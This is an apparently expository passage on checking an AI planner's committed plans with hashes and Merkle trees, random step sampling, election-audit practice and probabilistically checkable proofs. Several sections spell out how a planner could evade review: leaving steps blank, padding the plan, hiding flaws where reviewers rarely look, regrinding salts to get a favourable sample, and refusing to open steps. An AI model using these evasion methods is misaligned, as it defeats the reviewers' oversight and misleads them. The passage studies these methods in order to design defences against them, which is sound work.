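A safer method is to nest the hashes the way the plan nests its steps. The planner first builds a small Merkle tree over steps 14.1, 14.2 and 14.3. It then makes leaf 14 of the main tree by hashing together the number 14, a salt, the summary line "Check the copied records," the number of smaller steps (three) and the root of the small tree. This fixes the position of step 14.2 and prevents the planner from adding a step 14.4 later. If the planner commits to zero smaller steps, it cannot break the step down when the reviewer asks for more detail.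 The hash includes the summary because the planner could otherwise reword the line the reviewer read first while keeping the detailed steps the same. Opening step 14.2 takes the summary of step 14 and seven sibling hashes, two from the small tree and five from the main one, which total 224 bytes.

The planner also needs to commit to the total number of steps. To pair up the hashes in a Merkle tree, some programs repeat the last hash on any level with an odd number of them. With 20 leaves, the levels have 20, 10 and then 5 hashes, so the program repeats the fifth, which covers steps 17 to 20. If the leaves don't include their step numbers, a 24-step plan that carries out steps 17 to 20 twice has the same root as the 20-step plan. The planner can prevent this by sending the number of steps with the root. The reviewer also needs that number to pick a step at random.

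### What a matching root does not establish

If an opened step matches the root, the reviewer knows that this text was in this position when the planner sent the root. The text may still be worthless. A planner can commit to a blank, to "details to follow," or to the same paragraph copied into all 20 steps, and every step will match the root. The text may also be false, like the coding agent's report on the migration that Yang and colleagues studied. The reviewer has to read and judge the opened steps, and the root doesn't show whether the closed ones are any good.

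A root also doesn't show when the planner wrote the text. The planner might have worked out step 14 while drafting the summary or filled it in a second before sending the root. This timing doesn't matter for preventing late fabrication, as long as the reviewer receives the root before choosing which steps to inspect. The reviewer can ensure that order by keeping the root and choosing afterward.

Outsiders cannot be sure when a hash was made, because they see only the date that someone wrote next to it. IETF's *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), a draft technical standard, gives the example of an AI company that registers its model and safety evaluations. Regulators ask how they can know the company did not backdate the registration. The draft proposes having an outside service place the hash in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that the company does not control. It also warns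 that existing systems may use the label "anchored" in a different sense.

A planner might also send more than one root. It could commit to both a careful plan and a fast one, then open whichever gives the better answer, and either opening would be valid. The reviewer should therefore accept only one root per review and record any replacement, because the commitment hardly binds a planner that can start over after a difficult question.

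A commitment also cannot force the planner to open a step. Suppose again that 8 of the 20 steps are blank and the reviewer picks one at random. If the planner may refuse and have the reviewer pick another step, it can refuse whenever the step is blank and always pass. If a refusal counts as a failed check, the reviewer has an 8 in 20 chance of catching the planner, the same as with a saved copy.

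The rule has to cover every reason for not opening a step, including a lost salt, a crashed program or a claim that the detail is confidential, because the reviewer cannot tell an honest excuse from a false one. If some steps are confidential, the company can name in advance someone allowed to see them.

### Anthropic's ledger of undisclosed vulnerabilities

Anthropic has used commit-and-reveal publicly since April 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of security vulnerabilities in widely used software. Over 99% of them were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. On April 7, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, published 15 SHA-3 hashes of vulnerability reports and working attack programs. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting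 the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

Carlini and colleagues name preimage resistance as the property they rely on, and add that "similar reasons" stop them from revealing a different document later. Preventing that requires collision resistance, because the publisher chooses both documents and could search for two with the same hash before publishing anything. SHA-3 has both properties, so the difference has no effect here, but it would with MD5, which is not collision resistant.

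They also concede in a footnote that the files could be empty. Reviewers could spot a completely empty file, because without a salt every empty file has the same well-known hash, but the hash would not reveal a file of nonsense.

In May, Anthropic added a public ledger with one hash per finding. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, described it on a security mailing list the next day. It had up to 1,611 entries, and according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, it did not name the affected project until the project had fixed the bug. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 entries. Each entry now becomes public in stages:

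| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic notifies the project | The hash and the date committed |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, severity ratings and date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the finding's identifier, the project and the type of bug, with the text behind the hash |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an entry. The text behind each hash is a structured file with fixed fields, such as the project, the location of the bug and the steps to reproduce it. The fields are in sorted order with no spaces between them. One extra space would change the hash and make an honest opening fail, so plans written in ordinary language need a similarly strict formatting rule.

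The recipe for hashing the report includes no salt, but a long technical report is hard to guess word for word. One of the report's fields is the hash of a separate program that demonstrates the bug, so Anthropic can release the report and be bound to the program without releasing it. Merkle trees use the same technique.

If someone edits a finding, Anthropic gives the new version its own hash and entry in the public ledger, marks the old entry as withdrawn and keeps its hash on the list. If an outside security firm later revises a severity rating, the finding's page shows both the new rating and the original. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) counted 419 withdrawn entries and 1,654 duplicates in the November ledger. The duplicates were real reports with valid hashes, but they described bugs that Anthropic had already committed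 to in other entries. Nobody could have detected the duplication from the hashes, just as a reviewer cannot tell from a root that a planner pasted one paragraph into several steps.

If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the contents are never published. Readers see a hash, a date and the word "withdrawn," and have to take the reason on trust. That is reasonable for bug reports, since a company has good reasons to retract a mistaken one. In a plan review, withdrawing an entry would mean refusing to reveal it, and would have to count as a failure.

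The dates are the weakest part of the ledger. When it opened in May, Anthropic (2026) described the hashes as a way to prove both that a finding existed and when the company had committed to it. In the more careful November version, Anthropic explains that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date when it computed the hash or first listed it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported in about September that the ledger had received only two bulk updates since its launch. An entry dated July that first appeared in a late-August update proves to outsiders only that the text existed in late August. A gap like this would defeat the purpose of a planner's commitment. If the reviewer chose step 14 at 9:30 but received the root at 10:00, a log entry stating that the planner committed at 9:00 doesn't prove that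 the plan was fixed before the reviewer chose.

Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's summary page listed 421 findings as patched, while the ledger marked 202 as fixed. The hashes commit Anthropic to the text of each finding but not to the figures it publishes about the findings.

Anthropic has also been late to open some of its findings. In June, Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten findings that had passed the company's 90-day deadline without being opened, with 168 more due to reach it within a month. On November 16, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some serious findings were still undisclosed after more than 90 days. It gave the projects 30 more days, after which it will publish the reports. The delay may well protect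 users whose software is still unpatched, but the hashes could not prevent it, and the people waiting could not treat a missed deadline as a failed check.

Readers who saved an earlier version of the record can at least catch a deleted entry by comparing that version with the current one. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, and it publishes a checksum of the whole record with each dated version. A Merkle root over the 7,349 entries would let a reader check one entry with 13 sibling hashes, but it would save little here because the full list of hashes is under half a megabyte.

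### First Proof's encrypted answers

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians used a similar method to test AI systems on research-level mathematics. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, published ten questions from their own work. They had already solved each one, with a proof of about five pages or less, but had never put the answers online. They posted the answers in encrypted form and planned to release them about a week later, on February 13. Until then, anyone could try the questions with an AI system and share the results.

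Keeping the answers secret meant that the AI systems could not look them up. Posting them in advance gave some assurance that the mathematicians had not worked them out after seeing the AI systems' output. Several questions ask for a yes or a no, so a plain hash of that one word would have given the answer away. The full proofs are much too long to guess.

An encrypted file contains the whole text, so only the key has to be sent later, whereas a hash requires sending the text itself. But encryption can be less binding than hashing, because some widely used ciphers let someone prepare a file that decrypts to two different readable texts under two different keys. Abouzaid and colleagues do not name their cipher. There is no reason to suspect them of doing this, and publishing a hash of each answer alongside the encrypted files would have ruled it out. They also committed to releasing all ten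 answers together, so anyone would have noticed a missing one.

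## How many steps must a reviewer open, and who picks them?

A commitment stops the planner from changing its steps, but the reviewer still has to find the bad ones, and few people will read all of a long plan. Suppose the database migration has grown to 200 detailed steps and the planner has committed to every one. A step is *bad* if a reviewer who opened it would reject it, for example because it is blank or deletes the old tables before anyone has checked the copies. How many steps the reviewer must open depends mostly on how many are bad, which the reviewer doesn't know.

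### The odds of opening a bad step

Suppose the plan has n steps, b of them are bad, and the reviewer opens k different steps at random. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k steps from n. All these choices are equally likely, and C(n − b, k) of them contain no bad step. The chance of opening at least one bad step is therefore

P = 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)

You get the same number by following the openings one at a time. With 20 bad steps among 200, the first opening misses them with probability 180/200. If it does, the second misses with probability 179/199, and so on. The product of 22 such fractions is 8.6%, so 22 openings catch the planner 91.4% of the time.

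A simpler program might draw each step number independently and sometimes pick the same step twice. Every draw then misses with the same probability, and the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − b/n)^k

With 20 bad steps among 200, 22 random draws have a 1 − 0.9^22, or 90.2%, chance of finding at least one. This is slightly lower than the chance with 22 different steps, because a repeated draw adds no new step. If only one of n steps is bad, opening k different steps finds it with probability exactly k/n, so opening 10 of 200 gives a 5% chance. Allowing repeats lowers that to 4.9%.

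For a 200-step plan and openings without repeats, the odds are:

| Bad steps | Caught with 10 openings | Caught with 22 openings | Openings needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 11% | 180 |
| 5 | 23% | 45% | 74 |
| 20 | 66% | 91% | 21 |
| 100 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 4 |

A reviewer can easily catch a planner that left much of its plan blank, because finding one blank step is enough. The length of the plan hardly matters. If a tenth of the steps are blank, opening 22 at random gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one, whether the plan has 200 steps or a million.

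A random sample often misses a single disastrous step. If a migration plan has 199 careful steps and one that destroys the only copy of the order history, a reviewer who opens 22 steps at random will approve it 89% of the time. That 89% is the check's *soundness error*, the probability that a false claim passes, where the claim is that every step is sound. No way of drawing the sample removes the problem, since the reviewer finds the bad step only by opening it. In the theory of proofs, the solution is to rewrite the whole argument so that one error shows up in many places.

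The real odds are worse than the table shows because the formulas assume that the reviewer recognizes every bad step they open. That is reasonable for a step left blank, but Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers often missed defects that didn't fail visibly. If the reviewer recognizes a bad step only half the time, opening 22 steps gives about a 68% chance of catching a plan with 20 bad steps, and a 90% chance takes about 45 openings.

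The planner also decides how many steps there are. It could add 1,800 trivial steps ("Open the settings file," "Close the settings file") to a plan with 20 blanks. The blanks would then make up 1% of the plan, and 22 random openings would find one only about 20% of the time. Reviewers reward this padding when they count every step equally, whatever it does.

### Why the planner must not know the choice

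These formulas assume that the bad steps are already fixed and that only the reviewer's choice is random. If the planner learns that choice before committing, the chance of catching a bad step drops to zero.

Election auditors, who check a random sample of paper ballots against the machines' records, make this a formal condition. *MERGE* (2024), on in-person voting at remote locations, lets a cheater spread wrong vote records over the ballots in any pattern, as long as the cheater commits to the records before the random draw. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) sets up a game between an auditor and an adversary, who may look at the ballots before sorting them into batches. The batches then stay fixed throughout the audit. The limit on the auditor's error must hold for every such adversary, with probabilities based only on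 the audit's own randomness.

A planner can evade review if it can predict even roughly which steps reviewers will open. Suppose reviewers usually open the 60 steps whose summaries mention things like deletion, passwords or payments. The planner can write those 60 properly and leave 20 of the other 140 blank. A reviewer who opens 22 steps, all from the usual 60, will never find a blank. A reviewer who opens 11 of the usual steps and 11 drawn at random from the whole plan has a 70% chance of finding at least one, compared with 91% for 22 random openings.

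If reviewers opened the same kinds of steps throughout a model's training, and their approval counted as success, the model could learn to put its effort into those steps without plotting to do so or even representing the reviewers' habits.

Opening steps at random, with the same chance for each, is the best defense against a planner that knows the reviewer's habits. Suppose the reviewer opens k of the plan's n steps, and let q_i be the chance of opening step i. These chances add up to k, so their average is k/n. A planner with one bad step to hide will put it where q_i is lowest. The lowest chance can't exceed k/n, and it equals k/n only if every step has the same chance, so favoring some steps makes the reviewer less likely to catch the bad one.

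Plan trees make it easy to give steps unequal chances of inspection by accident. A reviewer might pick one of the 20 main steps at random and then, if it has smaller steps, pick one of those at random. Step 13, which has none, has a 1 in 20 chance of being picked, while step 14.2, one of three, has a 1 in 60 chance. If the planner had split step 14 into 50 smaller steps, each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The reviewer's software should number all the most detailed steps in a single list and draw from that at random. It can do this because the planner has committed to how many smaller steps each step has.

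### Random steps, important steps and suspicious steps

Even chances are best only if all steps matter equally, and they don't. Suppose that eight of the 200 steps could do serious damage, such as deleting the old tables and switching the website over, and that the reviewer can tell which eight from the summaries. Suppose also that the reviewer has time for 30 openings and that the planner knows the reviewer's method but not the random draws. The chances of catching three kinds of plan are:

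| How the reviewer uses 30 openings | One bad step among the dangerous eight | One bad step that looks routine | 20 blanks placed where the method looks least |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 15% | 15% | 97% |
| The 30 most important steps | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The dangerous eight, then 22 at random from the rest | 100% | 11% | 92% |

If reviewers choose steps at random, any step could be checked, but one that deletes database tables is no more likely to be checked than one that renames a folder. Reviewers who instead open the steps that look dangerous catch every error in those steps, but they miss errors in steps that look routine, and the planner can predict which steps nobody will read.

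The mixture in the last row loses little, and the reviewer can work out its proportions. If a bad step would do damage w_i and the reviewer opens it with probability q_i, the damage that gets through is on average w_i × (1 − q_i). A planner that intends harm will pick the step where that number is largest, so the reviewer should choose the probabilities that make the largest value as small as possible. If a bad step among the eight does 100 times the damage of a bad step elsewhere, the best use of 30 openings is to open each of the eight with a probability of about 99% and each of the other 192 with a probability of about 11.5%. Opening all eight and 22 of the rest comes very close to that. If the dangerous steps were only twice as bad, always opening all eight would use too many of the openings on them.

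The reviewer should judge the two groups separately. The soundness of the eight hand-picked steps is not evidence about the other 192. Only the 22 steps opened at random provide that evidence. If 20 or more of the 192 were bad, a random sample of 22 would have contained no bad steps less than 10% of the time.

Most people do neither of these things. They read the summaries, open whatever looks odd, and keep opening more detailed steps until they are satisfied. Suppose the 200 steps form a tree with 8 main steps, 5 parts to each main step, and 5 detailed steps to each part. A reviewer who picked at random at every level would reach a particular bad step 1 time in 200. If the reviewer uses the summaries and picks the right branch three times out of four at each level, the chance rises to 42% after three openings, fewer than any other method would need for the same chance.

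But the chance depends on the clues in the summaries, which the planner writes. If the main step has a bland summary, the reviewer has to guess at the top level, and the chance falls to about 7%. A planner could also plant something odd but harmless elsewhere to use up the reviewer's time. In the debates that Barnes and colleagues ran, an opponent who knew the subject and wanted to win looked for the weak claim. Such a reviewer depends less on how the summaries are worded.

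Reviewers can safely follow their suspicions only after the planner has committed to the whole tree, because each question helps the planner guess the next one. Following suspicions is also the method most likely to reveal a contradiction between steps, since what a reviewer reads in one step gives them a reason to open another. A reviewer might therefore save a few openings to follow up on what they find in the dangerous and random steps.

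### Letting the root choose the steps

Sometimes no reviewer is present to pick the steps. A company may want software to approve plans automatically, or an auditor may want to check months later that the opened steps were not cherry-picked. One solution is for the planner's software to compute the choice from the Merkle root. It hashes the root together with the number 1 and converts the result into a step number, then repeats this with 2, 3 and so on until it has enough steps. Anyone who has the root can repeat the calculation and confirm that the planner opened the right ones.

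Cryptographers call this the *Fiat–Shamir* method, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986. Chiesa and Yogev, in *Subquadratic SNARGs in the Random Oracle Model*, describe how Silvio Micali used it in the 1990s to turn a long proof into a short one that anyone can check without talking to the prover. The prover builds a Merkle tree over the long proof and hashes the root to determine which places the verifier would have asked to read. It then sends the root, the contents of those places and their sibling hashes. The prover can't choose the places directly, because it must fix the proof before it has a root and can't predict what the root will hash to.

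But a planner learns its sample before anyone else does, so if the sample includes a blank step, the planner can discard that version and try again. It doesn't have to change the plan's text, because changing the salt of one step gives a new root and a new sample. The salts that keep confidential steps hidden therefore also let the planner try as many times as it wants.

The plan with 20 blank steps passes a review of 22 openings about 10% of the time. If the planner tries t versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^t, which is 65% for 10 versions and 90% for 22. On average the planner needs about ten. Each new version takes around ten hashes, because only the hashes between the changed step and the root need recomputing, so a laptop can try ten versions in less than a thousandth of a second. A check that catches a single version 90% of the time is therefore close to worthless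 against a planner that can keep trying new ones.

One remedy is to open many more steps. Chiesa and Yogev's rule for proofs is that, to keep the overall chance of cheating down to ε against a prover that can compute t hashes, the chance of cheating successfully in a single try must be about ε/t. In their example, one run of the verifier misses a false claim half the time, so limiting a prover that can compute 2^64 hashes to a 1 in 2^64 chance takes 128 runs.

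That is acceptable for a computer reading single bits of a proof, but much less so for a person reading steps. A planner with a modern graphics card could try a trillion versions of the plan in about an hour. To limit its chance of getting 20 blanks through to 10%, the reviewer would have to open 148 of the 200 steps. If only one step is bad, the reviewer would have to open all 200, because even with 199 opened, the planner would need to try only about 200 versions to get the bad step left out.

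The better remedy is to generate a random number only after the planner has handed over the root, then hash the two together to pick the steps. The planner can still prepare a thousand versions, but it can't tell which one will do well.

A limit of one submission per plan is useful only together with that random number. If the sample comes from the root alone, the planner can retry in private and submit once. If the sample also depends on a later random number, each retry requires another submission, which the reviewer can see and refuse. Without the limit, a bad plan submitted ten times again has a 65% chance of being accepted. An ordinary automated loop that regenerates a plan until the checker accepts it would make these repeated submissions even if nobody intended to cheat.

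### Where the random number comes from

If the planner only has to convince the reviewer, the reviewer's own computer can draw the random number that picks the steps. An outsider has no reason to trust that number, because the company that owns the plan might draw several samples and keep the most flattering one. Election officials have the same problem, since the losing side must be able to trust the sample.

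Election auditors start from a short random number, the *seed*, which a published program expands into a list of ballots. *SOBA* (2011), a design for checking individual ballots without revealing how anyone voted, suggests making the seed with ten-sided dice or from numbers that observers and officials each contribute, and specifies that officials should select it only once. *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (2022) adds that the election authority should commit in advance to the program and to how it will choose the seed. Otherwise an official could see the dice roll and then pick a program that gives the sample they prefer.

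When people combine their numbers, whoever contributes last can see the others and try out values until the result suits them. To prevent this, everyone should publish a salted hash of their number before anyone reveals one. Refusing to reveal a number has to count as a failure, just as it does when a planner refuses to open a step.

### Colorado's dice

Colorado has checked its elections this way since 2017. Voters mark paper ballots, and the scanner's software keeps a *cast vote record* of how the machine read each ballot card. Auditors then compare a random sample of the paper cards with their records. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials set in advance the largest chance they will accept of letting a wrong outcome stand.

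The schedule is in the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024). The state amended it a year ago, in the Colorado Department of State's *Notice of Permanent Adoption* (2025), which added the election-night upload and left the order of the other events alone. For counties whose equipment can export vote records, the sequence is now:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 32 days before the election | The state publishes the risk limits, at most 5% for statewide contests and 10% for countywide ones |
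| Election night | Counties hash their first vote records and upload them, so that the state can estimate how many ballots it will need to check |
| Friday after the election | The Secretary of State picks the contests to audit |
| Day 10, by 2 p.m. | Counties finish counting for the audit, then hash and upload the vote records and the list showing where they store each batch of paper |
| Day 13 | Members of the public roll ten-sided dice for a seed of at least 20 digits, and by midnight the state publishes the list of ballots to check |
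| After that | Audit boards with members from different parties check the seals, pull the chosen cards and report the votes on them |

Colorado's counties counted ballots until November 14, 2025 (Colorado Department of State, 2025), and the dice meeting took place on November 17. The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) lists the digits of the seed, 54023377576816319259. Anyone can enter the seed into the state's open-source software and get the same list of ballots.

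This order of events blocks two kinds of cheating. If the dice were rolled before the upload, a dishonest county clerk could commit late fabrication by looking at the chosen paper ballots, changing their records to match, and leaving every other false record in place. If anyone could predict the dice, malicious software could misread only the ballots that nobody was going to check. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) describes a subtler risk. If the seed is known before the ballots are in a fixed order, a cheat might arrange the stacks so that the chosen positions hold ballots that support the false result. Colorado's rule therefore also requires counties to keep the paper ballots in the order in which they scanned them.

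However, the counties send the hashes to the state, and Rule 25 does not require the state to publish them before the dice meeting. The public therefore has to trust the state's word that the uploads arrived on time, much as readers of Anthropic's ledger had to trust its "date committed."

Colorado can check a small sample of ballots because a wrong election result requires many wrong records. Suppose a candidate leads by 10% of the ballots cast. One misread ballot can change the gap by at most two votes, so at least 5% of the records must be wrong if the candidate really lost. A random sample of 59 ballots then has a 95% chance of including a wrong record. For a 1% lead, the sample must be about 600 ballots. Colorado's own formulas are more elaborate, but the closest of the chosen contests still determines how many ballots the auditors check. A plan has no margin of victory, and a single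 wrong step can ruin it, so a small random sample could easily miss the error.

In Colorado's election audits, dice rolls determine which ballots are checked, but the Secretary of State chooses the contests, and that choice became an issue this fall. After the November 3 midterms, Republicans in six counties refused to certify the results, which were already official. *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* (Robinson, 2026) quotes the Boulder County party's complaint that the audit covered only "races won by wide margins." The county clerk called the refusal a political stunt, and the Republican on the county's review board said he was not claiming evidence of wrongdoing.

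Whatever the motive behind it, the complaint points to a real limit of the method. According to slides on the Colorado Secretary of State's website, auditing one contest does not limit the risk for others. Auditors record every contest on each card they pull, but a sample large enough for a landslide may be far too small for a close local race. The rule lists closeness first among the factors the Secretary must consider when choosing contests, but does not require the Secretary to choose the closest race.

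The choice of contests also comes a week before the final upload, so someone planning to cheat would know which contests were safest to tamper with while the counties were still counting. The new election-night upload reduces this risk, but only for ballots counted by then. A reviewer who announces "I'll be looking at the security steps" before the planner commits makes the same mistake, even if dice later pick the individual steps.

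Choosing steps unpredictably doesn't help if the reviewer samples from the wrong set. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) lists the assumptions of an election audit, including that nobody has altered the paper ballots and that officials know how many there are. If the paper and electronic counts differ by a known number, officials can make up the difference with imaginary invalid ballots. A reviewer can likewise count each missing step as bad.

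Election auditors can also compare the records with something reliable, the paper ballots. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (Rivest, 2018) treats the ballots as the ground truth, so a full and correct hand count gives the right result by definition. A reviewer who opens step 14 of a plan sees only what the planner wrote and has no independent record to check it against.

The Denver Focal's *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026) reports that the latest audit found no discrepancies due to voting-system errors, and the state says the audits have found none since they began in 2017. This is good evidence about the scanners but weaker evidence about how well the procedure would work against a determined cheat, because there is no sign that one has tried.

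If the sample turns up too many mismatches, the state adds random ballots until the evidence meets the risk limit or the county has counted every ballot by hand. The auditors may not explain the mismatches away or replace the sample with a new one. A reviewer who finds one blank among 22 opened steps can follow the same rule by opening more of the original plan or rejecting it. The planner may not fix that step and resubmit the plan for another 22 openings.

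## How do probabilistically checkable proofs expose a single false step?

If one of 200 committed steps is bad, a reviewer who opens 22 at random misses it 89% of the time. A contradiction between two steps, such as six hours offline in step 14 and a ten-minute interruption in step 15, is even harder to find. The reviewer has to open both steps, and 22 random openings include both only 1.2% of the time.

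Computer scientists faced the same difficulty with long proofs, where one wrong line can invalidate the whole argument. In their theory, a *prover* (the planner here) makes a claim and a *verifier* (the reviewer) checks it. The verifier checks whether items are consistent with each other rather than judging each one alone, and the prover writes the proof in a code that turns one inconsistency into a great many.

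### Checking one border of a colored map

Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg all border one another, so a map of them needs four colors if neighbors must differ. Suppose a prover claims to have colored it with three.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, designed a way to check such claims without showing the verifier the coloring. Each round has five steps:

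1. The prover swaps its three colors around at random, so that everything red might become blue, everything blue green and everything green red.
2. It locks the color of each country in a separate labeled box and sends the boxes without the keys.
3. The verifier picks one border at random, such as the one between France and Germany.
4. The prover sends the keys to those two boxes.
5. The verifier opens them and rejects the claim unless they contain two different colors.

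An honest prover with a proper coloring passes every round. If no proper coloring exists, at least one border has a fault however the prover fills the boxes, and the verifier picks a faulty border with probability at least 1/m, where m is the number of borders. The four countries have six borders, so the verifier catches the false claim in one round with probability at least 1/6.

The prover passes k rounds with probability at most (1 − 1/m)^k. Goldreich and colleagues use m² rounds, which brings this below e^(−m). For the four countries, that means 36 rounds, and the prover passes all of them about 0.14% of the time.

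The prover has to lock the boxes before the verifier names the border. Otherwise it could put red in one box and blue in the other once it knew the border, and this late fabrication would pass every round on any map without a coloring behind it. In the digital version, the prover encrypts the colors. Each encrypted message has only one possible decryption, so even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot change a color. A salted hash is weaker in this respect, because it binds the prover only as long as nobody can find a collision.

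The protocol applies to much more than maps. *NP* is the class of claims that have a reasonably short proof which a computer can check quickly, and three-coloring is *NP-complete*, which means that a program can turn any claim in NP into a map that has a proper coloring exactly when the claim is true. (In general these "maps" are networks of points and connecting lines that nobody could draw as countries.)

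The rounds don't save the verifier any work. If a map has 200 borders and only one is bad, a round finds it 0.5% of the time, and the verifier needs 460 rounds for a 90% chance of finding it. Opening every box at once would show whether the coloring is valid and also reveal it. So the protocol checks a relation between two items and keeps the rest secret, but a single fault is still as hard to find as a single bad step in a plan.

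### Spreading one error over half a table

The way around this is to make the prover write its answer in a longer form. Suppose the answer is four bits, a1 to a4, with the values 1, 0, 1 and 1. The *parity* of a group of bits is 0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 if an odd number are. There are 16 ways to select some of the four bits, counting the selection of none, and the prover writes down the parity of each. The table compares the result with what the prover would have written if a3 had been 0:

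| Selection | Bits selected | Parity for 1011 | Parity for 1001 | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | none | 0 | 0 | |
| 0001 | a4 | 1 | 1 | |
| 0010 | a3 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0011 | a3, a4 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0100 | a2 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0101 | a2, a4 | 1 | 1 | |
| 0110 | a2, a3 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0111 | a2, a3, a4 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1000 | a1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1001 | a1, a4 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1010 | a1, a3 | 0 | 1 | yes |
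| 1011 | a1, a3, a4 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1100 | a1, a2 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1101 | a1, a2, a4 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1110 | a1, a2, a3 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1111 | all four | 1 | 0 | yes |

Changing one bit of the answer changes 8 of the 16 parities, because half of the selections include that bit. At any length, two different answers disagree on exactly half of their parities. For any bit on which they differ, each selection that includes it can be paired with an otherwise identical one that leaves it out, and the answers disagree on exactly one of the two parities. A single random lookup therefore distinguishes them half the time, and ten random lookups do so 99.9% of the time.

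Coding theorists call this the Walsh–Hadamard code. Harsha and Grochow (2007), in *Linearity Testing*, introduce it as the first tool for building PCPs.

### Testing every rule with one lookup

The verifier doesn't know the right answer, so it can't compare the table with one. What it knows are the rules that the answer has to obey. Suppose there are five, where adding bits means taking their parity, so that 1 + 1 = 0:

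1. a1 = 1
2. a1 + a2 = 1
3. a2 + a3 = 1
4. a3 + a4 = 0
5. a4 = 0

Only the answer 1011 obeys rules 1 to 4, and it breaks rule 5, so no answer obeys all five. A prover that falsely claims that some answer does can commit to 1011 and break only one rule. A verifier that checks one rule at random would catch the false claim one time in five, or one time in 200 if there were 200 rules and the answer broke only one.

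With the table of parities, the verifier can instead toss a coin for each rule and add up the rules whose coins land heads. Suppose these are rules 2, 3 and 5. The left-hand sides add up to a1 + a2 + a2 + a3 + a4, and a2 cancels because it appears twice, which leaves a1 + a3 + a4. The right-hand sides add up to 1 + 1 + 0, or 0. The entry for selection 1011 should therefore be 0, but it is 1, so the verifier rejects the claim.

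Every sum that includes rule 5 is wrong, and 16 of the 32 possible sums include it. If the answer breaks several rules, a sum is wrong when it includes an odd number of them, which is also true of half the sums. One lookup therefore has a 50% chance of exposing a single broken rule, whether there are five rules or five million.

Real calculations also involve multiplication. *The PCP Theorem in Lean*, a project to write the theorem in a form a computer can check, uses equations such as xy + z = 0, which can multiply two unknowns. The prover writes a second table for these equations, with the parity of every selection of products of two bits. Four bits have 16 products, so this table has 65,536 entries. The verifier can then add up rules as before, looking up the linear part in one table and the products in the other.

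It must also check that both tables describe the same four bits. It picks two random selections, multiplies their entries in the first table, and compares the result with the second table's entry for the matching products. If both tables are proper encodings but of different answers, the comparison fails at least a quarter of the time.

### A three-place test of the table itself

The prover writes these tables, and nothing so far stops it from writing entries that aren't the parities of any answer. Of the 65,536 possible 16-entry tables of zeros and ones, only 16 are proper encodings.

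The verifier can test for this by reading three places. The method comes from Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, and Harsha and Vasudev (2009), in *Linearity Testing over GF(2) via Fourier Analysis*, state it in two lines. The verifier picks two random selections x and y and looks up the entries f(x), f(y) and f(x + y), where x + y contains the bits that are in one selection but not both. It accepts if

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

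A proper encoding always passes because any bit that appears in both selections cancels. For example, 0011 selects a3 and a4, and 0110 selects a2 and a3. Combining them cancels a3 and leaves 0101, which selects a2 and a4. In the table for 1011, these three entries are 0, 1 and 1, and 0 + 1 = 1.

If the prover flips one of the 16 entries other than the first, the test fails for 42 of the 256 possible pairs of selections, or 16% of the time. In general, if a table differs from every proper encoding in at least a fraction δ of its places, the test fails with probability at least δ. A table that differs from every proper encoding in at least 5% of its places has less than a 1% chance of passing 100 such tests.

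A table with very few wrong entries may still pass, and the prover would put those entries where they help it most. The verifier therefore looks up each parity indirectly. To find the parity for selection 1011, it picks a random selection r, reads the entries for r and for 1011 + r, and adds them. Each of these two entries is equally likely to be anywhere in the table, so if 5% of the entries are wrong, the sum is right at least 90% of the time, wherever the prover put the errors.

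Together, these tests reject a false claim with some fixed probability. According to the lecture notes *Notes on Complexity Theory*, repeating them a constant number of times lowers the chance of accepting a false claim to one half. The whole check reads a handful of places, however many rules there are. But the tables become very large. The first has 16 entries for a 4-bit answer, about a million for 20 bits and around 10^60 for 200 bits, and the table of products is far larger.

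### The PCP theorem

The *PCP theorem* establishes that a proof of manageable length can do the same job. Let L be a set of true claims and x a claim of length n. In the notation that Umans, in *The PCP Theorem*, uses, L belongs to PCP[r(n), q(n)] if there is a verifier that runs in a time polynomial in n, tosses at most a constant times r(n) coins, reads at most a constant times q(n) places in a proof, and meets two conditions:

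- *Completeness:* if x is in L, there is a proof π for which Pr[the verifier accepts] = 1.
- *Soundness:* if x is not in L, then for every proof π*, Pr[the verifier accepts] ≤ 1/2.

The theorem is

NP = PCP[log n, 1]

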